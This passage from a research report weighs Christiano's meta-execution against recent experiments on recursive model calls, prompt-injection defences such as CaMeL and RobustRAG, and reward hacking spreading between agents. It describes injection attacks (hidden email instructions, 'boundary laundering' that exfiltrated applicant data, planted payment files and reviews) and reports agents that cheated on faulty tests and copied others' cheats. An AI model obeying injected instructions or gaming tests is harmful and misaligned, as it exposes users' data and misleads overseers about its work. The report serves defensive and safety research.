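On both OOLONG tasks, a group of models whose lead model never read the whole input outperformed a single model that did. This is the best evidence so far for Christiano's view that dividing up the work need not make a system less capable. Calling other models helped most when every line of the input required some understanding, and helped little on BrowseComp-Plus, where an ordinary search could find the relevant documents.

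The gain comes largely from sparing a model long texts that it reads badly, so it should disappear when the model reads them well. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with other models and found this pattern. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on OOLONG when it read everything, 60.0 when it could call other models, and 55.0 when those models could also call others. On a simple search for one phrase in a long text, DeepSeek v3.2's score fell from 100% to 85% to 70% across the same three setups, while the average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 to 344.5.

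Wang's study is small, with 20 questions in each condition and a single run, and its OOLONG texts were at most half as long as the ones Zhang and colleagues used. Some of the scores reflect formatting more than reasoning. DeepSeek's OOLONG score rose from 0 to 42.1 with the help of other calls, but Wang found that in the zero-scoring run the model had located answers and written them in the wrong form. Kimi lost points by returning program code instead of an answer.

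One of the failures did come from losing sight of the text. The task was to find the "magic numbers" mentioned in a passage, which were arbitrary numbers hidden there. After two levels of calls, DeepSeek answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable. A reader who could see the passage would have been very unlikely to make that mistake.

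Whether deeper division helps depends on the model. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 improved from 58.0 with one level of calls to 76.0 with three. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, fell from 48.0 to 32.0 on OOLONG over the same range. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to programming errors, which multiply as levels are added. They also had to warn Qwen3-Coder against making too many calls, because it would otherwise make thousands for basic tasks. Christiano's scheme needs far more than three levels, so its copies would have to divide work very reliably.

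A further experiment separated skill at dividing a problem from skill at solving the parts. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% by itself and 50.6% when it could store the problem and call copies of itself. Despite this overall gain, its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When the researchers added hints on how to divide the problems, these two scores rose to 32.0% and 46.0%, and the overall score rose to 65.6%. The model could evidently solve many of the pieces but had not divided the problems well on its own. This supports Wei Dai's point that somebody has to supply the judgment needed to divide a problem.

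Christiano can reply that a model may learn this judgment. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model dividing up work. Its scores on the four main tasks, which were unrelated to the training examples, rose by a median of 28%, and it made fewer mistakes while working. The training focused on the lead model's decisions, because answering a question about one part is much like answering any other request. The results are encouraging for distillation, although the researchers had to filter out or repair many errors in the larger model's examples.

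None of this shows that the parts can be small. The instructions tell the lead model that each call can take about 500,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel, and advise it not to "be afraid to put a lot of context into them". Qwen3-Coder's instructions recommend about 200,000 characters per call, to save time. An entire OOLONG-Pairs input would fit into one such call. Large pieces work well for the designers' aim of overcoming the limits of a model's attention, but each can also hold a complete attack.

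A later design restricts each call more tightly. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a model opens a separate workspace for each subproblem, solves it there with access only to that workspace's text, and returns only the answer. This resembles the weaker version of HCH, but it lacks Christiano's level of indirection because the first workspace still starts with the problem itself rather than a pointer to it.

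### One step per call

The most extreme division of work so far was on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs take at least 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move to a separate group of model calls. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next group.

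Models that attempt the whole puzzle in one go start to fail at around six discs. The divided system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. The system sampled at least three answers for each move, so a full run took more than 3.1 million calls. An ordinary program could list the moves almost instantly, but Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle because it tests whether a model can follow a known procedure for a very long time.

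Voting made the difference. The system kept asking until one answer led every other by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Suppose p is 0.999. With one call per move, the first mistake would then come after about 1,000 moves on average. With a required lead of three, the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake is about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more calls per step. This is reliability amplification working as Christiano described it, on a scale nobody had tried in 2016.

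The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they nearly were. In two runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong both times. The system also discarded very long or badly formatted answers, since these often came from calls in which the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Still, one move needed 18 votes, because in several calls the model mistook the bottom disc of a stack for the top one.

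*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that the method fails on a harder puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces change places by sliding and jumping along a line. With one move per call and voting, o4-mini solved the puzzle 76% of the time with 11 pieces on each side, 16% with 12 and never with 13, which takes only 195 moves. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, and voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If each answer has a 40% chance of being right, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct move to about 23%.

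Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by having the model work out eight moves at a time when the votes on a move disagree. These longer attempts start from the current position and the one before it, and the system counts what they imply for the disputed move. A wrong choice often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. The share of puzzles solved rose from 0% to 76% for o4-mini with 13 pieces a side, and from 0% to 80% for GPT-5.2 with 17.

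Dividing the puzzle generally worked better than having the model write the whole solution at once, as Christiano would expect. But the finest division failed until the model was given a wider view, as Wei Dai would expect. That view covered only eight moves, which suggests that copies may sometimes need a little more context rather than the whole. However, the system accepts a move without looking ahead if all the votes agree, so a mistake that every call makes still gets through. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggle with different moves, so a mixed group might help, but Christiano's copies all come from one agent.

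### From puzzles to a user's wishes

The experiments differ most in who decided how to divide the work and in how much one worker could read.

| Experiment | Who chose the division | What one worker could read |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | Experts who had read the whole review | One step, with up to about 600 characters of evidence |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model, following written advice | Up to about 500,000 characters |
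| Meyerson and colleagues | The researchers | The rules, the strategy, the last move and the complete position |
| Christiano's proposal | Copies that have not seen the whole | A few short messages |

The million-step result looks closest to meta-execution because each call does so little, but every call saw the complete state of the puzzle, a list of 20 numbers, and a strategy that determined its next move. The calls therefore resemble the workers who imitate a Turing machine by following a given program, whereas Christiano needs copies that can find the program themselves. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a suitable way to divide the problem, and that some important problems may have none, or none that anyone could feasibly find. In a small extension, the model split multiplication problems into parts by itself. With enough votes, it solved every problem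 with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, though multiplication also has exact rules and a single right answer.

Theory leaves the same gap. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that models which call themselves to great depth can solve problems far beyond those a single model can solve with the same amount of working text. With a fixed number of levels, they can do no more than a single model that manages its working text well, for example by summarising it as it goes. The proof supports Christiano's preference for very deep trees. But it lets the text in each call grow with the size of the problem, and it shows only that a suitable way of dividing the work exists, not that copies would find it.

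How well divided work goes also depends on what one worker has to tell the next. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) includes a simulated household in which one agent looks for objects and another moves them. The first can report that an egg is on a certain countertop, and the second needs little else. In an online shopping task, one agent searches and another chooses from a summary of products, prices and options. The summary may leave out a detail that would have changed the choice, and the second agent cannot notice the omission. Ought's judges failed in the same way when they overlooked missing evidence.

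A request from a user is more like the shopping task, and often harder, because the user may not have stated what matters most. Puzzles and counting tasks have a clear definition of success, so researchers can tell which answers are wrong and adjust the method. Only Ought's experiment required workers to interpret what a person meant, and it produced the weakest results of all these experiments. But it is several years older than the experiments with models, and its human workers disagreed widely with one another. Current models might judge the same steps far more consistently.

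Christiano therefore has strong evidence that groups can search, count and follow procedures without any member reading everything. Wei Dai doubts that they can interpret what somebody wants, and the limited evidence on that tends to support him. A direct test would give copies an ambiguous request in pieces of a few words, let them decide how to divide it, and compare how often they and a single reader notice the second meaning.

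## Whether separating the pieces stops real attacks

Christiano designed meta-execution to protect overseers, so its drawbacks are justified only if it stops attacks. Several defences for language models also keep parts of an input apart. Most address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in data and a language model reads it as an instruction. For example, an email might tell an AI assistant to forward the user's other messages to a stranger. None of the experiments below tests meta-execution, and the comparisons with it are this report's own.

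### Planning without reading the data

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. A privileged model talks to the user, plans the work and can use tools such as email. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by labels such as "$email-summary-1" and never receives the text they stand for, so the labels work like Christiano's pointers.

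*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which builds on this idea. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planning model sees only this request and writes a short program.
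2. The program fetches the email and stores it in a variable, which the planning model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns Bob's address. The program accepts only text in the form of an email address.
4. Before the program sends the reminder, the software running it checks where the address came from. If the address came from untrusted text and isn't one the user already trusts, the software can ask the user to approve it.

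A hidden instruction to forward the user's messages fails because the program has no step that forwards anything, and the quarantined model can't add one. The fourth step fixes a flaw in Willison's original design, which let an attacker make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The fix depends on someone writing good policies and on users not approving every request out of habit.

In CaMeL, the quarantined model reads the whole email and may be completely corrupted by it, so the design limits what a corrupted model can do. Christiano instead hoped that each reader in meta-execution would see too little to be corrupted. CaMeL's results are therefore evidence about closed pointers, not about splitting the input into small pieces. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted and lets the planning model read all of it, whereas in Christiano's scheme the request itself may be the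 attack.

### What the protection costs

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in settings such as banking and travel and a set of attacks hidden in the data. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o with their own run of an undefended agent. Attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time against the undefended agent and never against CaMeL. Without attacks in the data, CaMeL solved 53.6% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 83.0% for the undefended agent. With attacks, CaMeL solved slightly more than the undefended agent, 54.5% compared with 50.0%.

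On the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The averages were higher, at about 3.6 and 6.1 times, because some tasks needed far more. These increases are small compared with the computation needed to divide a sentence into words.

Two later groups ran CaMeL again. *SecureClaw* (2026) used an adapted version on the full benchmark. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran 16 banking tasks three times each with GPT-5.2, both with and without CaMeL's policy checks.

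| Test of CaMeL | Ordinary tasks solved | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Published results, GPT-4o | 53.6% | 0% |
| *SecureClaw*, adapted version | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, policy checks off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| Garby and colleagues, policy checks on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |

The tests use different tasks and models, so the rows are not directly comparable. The policy checks greatly reduce the amount of useful work done, as the last two rows show. Separation alone defeats many attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking set, the attack needs a step that a plan for the user's task would not contain.

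The one attack that succeeded with the checks off was in a task where the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could carry out any instructions in the file. No planner read the attacker's text, but the program still followed it. A commenter had warned of this danger in meta-execution.

A planner that can't see the data must also prepare for everything the data might contain. This is hard when an agent operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that such plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches on AgentDojo. With up to five attempts per task, the paper's system kept at most 57% of the performance of an undefended agent that used a leading model, and it used 1.88 times as many tokens. A related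 design that calls the planner again before every action, which is closer to how Christiano's copies work, used 29.6 times as many.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instruction

Meta-execution involves many agents that send each other messages, whereas CaMeL protects a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the protection survives when several CaMeL agents work together and found that it doesn't in general.

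In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of all the job applicants' information. The coordinator gets the records from a database agent, has a quarantined model summarise them, and pastes the summary into a request for a notification agent to send it. The notification agent treats everything in the request as coming from its user. When the researchers hid an instruction in the database, the notification agent's planner read it and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

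The attack succeeded even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, because untrusted data from one agent became a trusted instruction for the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure "boundary laundering". Their remedy splits every request into two channels, one for the instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and one for data, which travels as variables that the planner can't see. The software blocks any instruction that depends on something a tool returned.

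They tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with the two channels. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The figures understate what a determined attacker could do, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark even without a defence, while other researchers have found attacks that work on all the leading models they tried.

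Christiano's copies already have a second channel, because they can pass on pointers without opening them. But when a copy opens a piece of the input and describes it, the next copy reads that answer as ordinary text. If the answer repeats or reflects an attack, the data has crossed the boundary. Meta-execution can't simply adopt the stricter rule that copies never read anything derived from the input, because the user's request starts behind a pointer and the copies would never learn what the user wanted. They could limit their answers to fixed forms such as yes or no, as Christiano does when the system reads out its final action, but that would make the descriptions of meaning he relies on elsewhere much harder to use. Without such a limit, the security of the boundary depends on how carefully the copies write their answers.

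Using both channels lowers task success only a little more than using CaMeL alone. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the second channel lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and the second channel by another 0.85. Some of the failures fit Wei Dai's objection. An agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for similar ones, and the coordinator's program used the wrong data without detecting the error.

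### False statements that stay data

Closed pointers can stop data from acting as an instruction, but the data may still be false. Garby and colleagues built their own agent on a mathematically proved system for tracking where data comes from. Attacks on the agent succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

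A rule against using untrusted files for payments blocks this attack, but it also stops the agent from paying a genuine bill that comes in a file. Garby and colleagues found that three of the 16 banking tasks required the agent to trust such a file. To do better, the agent would have to read and understand the file's contents to judge whether they look suspicious.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports a milder case. Its system blocked every injection on the benchmark except one. The user had asked to book one hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the hotel reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, including the planted recommendation, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack. Garby and colleagues note that four independently built systems fail on payment files or planted reviews like these, and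 regard such cases as a limit of the whole approach.

If a legitimate plan depends on what a web page shows, whoever controls the page can also use false data to influence which branch of the plan the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering" and found that checking the page with additional models did not reliably prevent it. However, the attacker can only steer the agent to branches that the planner wrote in advance. Meta-execution has no such list of branches, because copies decide what to ask next after seeing earlier answers, so a false answer could lead them to ask questions that nobody had planned.

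### Answering from separate documents

Another group of defences divides the reading among several model calls and combines their answers. These defences protect systems that search for documents and use them to answer a question. Usually, one model reads all the documents together, so a single malicious page can corrupt the whole answer.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into small groups. A model answers the question from each group without seeing the others. In one version, a program then counts how many of these answers contain each keyword, and a model writes the final answer from the frequent keywords without seeing the passages.

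Suppose a system is asked which mountain is the highest and answers separately from each of ten passages. Seven answers mention Everest, two are irrelevant, and a malicious passage produces the answer "Fuji". If a keyword must appear in at least three answers to be kept, "Fuji" is discarded. Even if the malicious passage completely controls the model that reads it, that model contributes only one answer.

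Because of this limit, Xiang and colleagues can calculate a guaranteed minimum quality for the final answer to a particular question. The guarantee holds whatever the malicious passages contain, and even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, as long as the number of malicious passages doesn't exceed a set maximum. On one set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. It could also guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the questions, while the ordinary system could not guarantee any. In tests with known attacks, RobustRAG cut their success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

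The guarantee holds only if useful clean passages outnumber malicious ones. In the mountain example, three malicious passages could replace three of the seven that mention Everest, leaving four against three. A fourth would give the malicious passages the majority. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person relying only on the passages couldn't answer correctly in that situation. Their experiments mostly allowed one malicious passage among ten.

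*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana et al., 2025) replaces the keyword count with a search for contradictions. The system answers from each document separately, compares every pair of answers, and finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. It breaks ties in favor of documents the search engine ranked higher. If the contradiction checker makes no mistakes and fewer than half the documents are malicious, the method selects exactly the clean ones.

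With an imperfect checker, the theorem holds only if at most a fifth of the documents are malicious, the number of documents is sufficiently large, and the checker's error rate is low. For ten documents with two malicious ones, the checker must wrongly flag a contradiction between two clean answers less than 6.25% of the time. The checker that Shen and colleagues used was about 91% accurate on ordinary test pairs and 70% on deliberately difficult ones, though these figures include other kinds of error.

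These results support one of Christiano's assumptions, that keeping readers apart prevents an input that corrupts one of them from directly corrupting the rest. But voting is meaningful in these systems because each document can be enough to answer the question by itself. Readers who each see only one word of a sentence can't meaningfully vote on what the sentence means. An attacker may also have written the entire message that reaches an overseer, in which case there are no clean pieces to outvote the malicious ones.

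Voting would be more useful when copies consult several dictionaries, experts or other outside sources. Each source would still need a reader, and RobustRAG's readers see whole passages. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) criticises RobustRAG for this and converts the raw text into structured claims before any agent can act on it. These claims are closer to Christiano's descriptions of meaning, but they may still be false.

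### Cheating that spreads between agents

Christiano feared that harmful patterns of behaviour might pass from copy to copy. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested something similar in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the problem.

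When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, a shared file showed the code that each teammate had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents copied the method of cheating but wrote their own code.

Detecting the cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the file, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents copy a cheat because an acceptance label looks like permission and because the code shows how to pass a test that honest solutions fail. Rejection removes the apparent permission, but agents can still read the code.

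Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the system labelled nothing as accepted. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12% by the same point. On a second problem, no agent cheated.

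In one experiment, agents first solved a problem while they could see either an accepted cheat or an empty file, and then faced a new problem with an empty file. Within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen the cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over and received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Passing on less of the earlier work removed most of the difference, which favours short messages between new agents, as in meta-execution. However, the notes were about a different problem and may have left out the cheat only because it was no longer relevant.

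The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The group of copies in Christiano's proposal could inherit either this resistance or Luna's weakness, so it matters that he requires the starting agent to be fairly secure already.

The agents in these experiments had not encountered any input designed to corrupt them, and every task was a programming problem that they could not pass honestly. But a similar pattern appeared when Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open problems. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that one agent found a way to cheat the evaluation system. The method spread through a shared library of successful work and later through direct messages. Some agents later objected, but Vaid notes that they lacked the tools to stop the spread. Meta-execution's store of saved answers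 could spread a bad answer in much the same way as the library. Closed pointers would limit exposure because a copy needn't open every saved answer. The system would also have to remove rejected answers rather than just label them, which Vaid proposes but did not test.

### Control, detection and truth

A defence can aim to keep an attack from taking control, to notice the attack, or to get a true answer despite it. In the case of the altered payment file, a fixed plan with a single payment keeps the attacker from adding a second transfer. Someone would notice the attack only if they saw enough of the file, and perhaps of earlier bills, to find the new account number odd. The agent needs a trustworthy source for the number, such as the supplier, to pay the right account.

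Christiano's notion of an attack is mainly about control, but he defined bad behaviour only loosely. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) offers a more exact standard for private data. An injection must not reveal anything about the user's data that it couldn't also reveal through a reference agent. This permits useful disclosures, such as a reply to a meeting request, but not the disclosure of a secret that the plan never releases. Meta-execution would need a comparable standard for cooperation before anyone could prove that it prevents an attacker from gaining control.

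Hiding the input can help with control but make attacks harder to detect. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a filter that reads everything a tool returns and removes suspicious text before the agent sees it. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the filter stopped the attacks as completely as CaMeL did, and the agent solved 74.1% of ordinary tasks, about 20 percentage points more than with CaMeL, but they warn that the benchmark's attacks are weak. A filter offers no guarantee against attacks it doesn't recognise, and Willison argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Separation can also hide an attack, because harmful work can be spread over parts that each look harmless, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes.

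Reaching a true answer requires evidence that the attacker doesn't control. RobustRAG gets this evidence from a majority of clean documents, but an overseer judging one AI system's argument may have no second source. An obfuscated argument could then mislead the copies even if they all stay cooperative. Even if security amplification, in Christiano's sense, succeeded completely, other methods would be needed to solve that problem.
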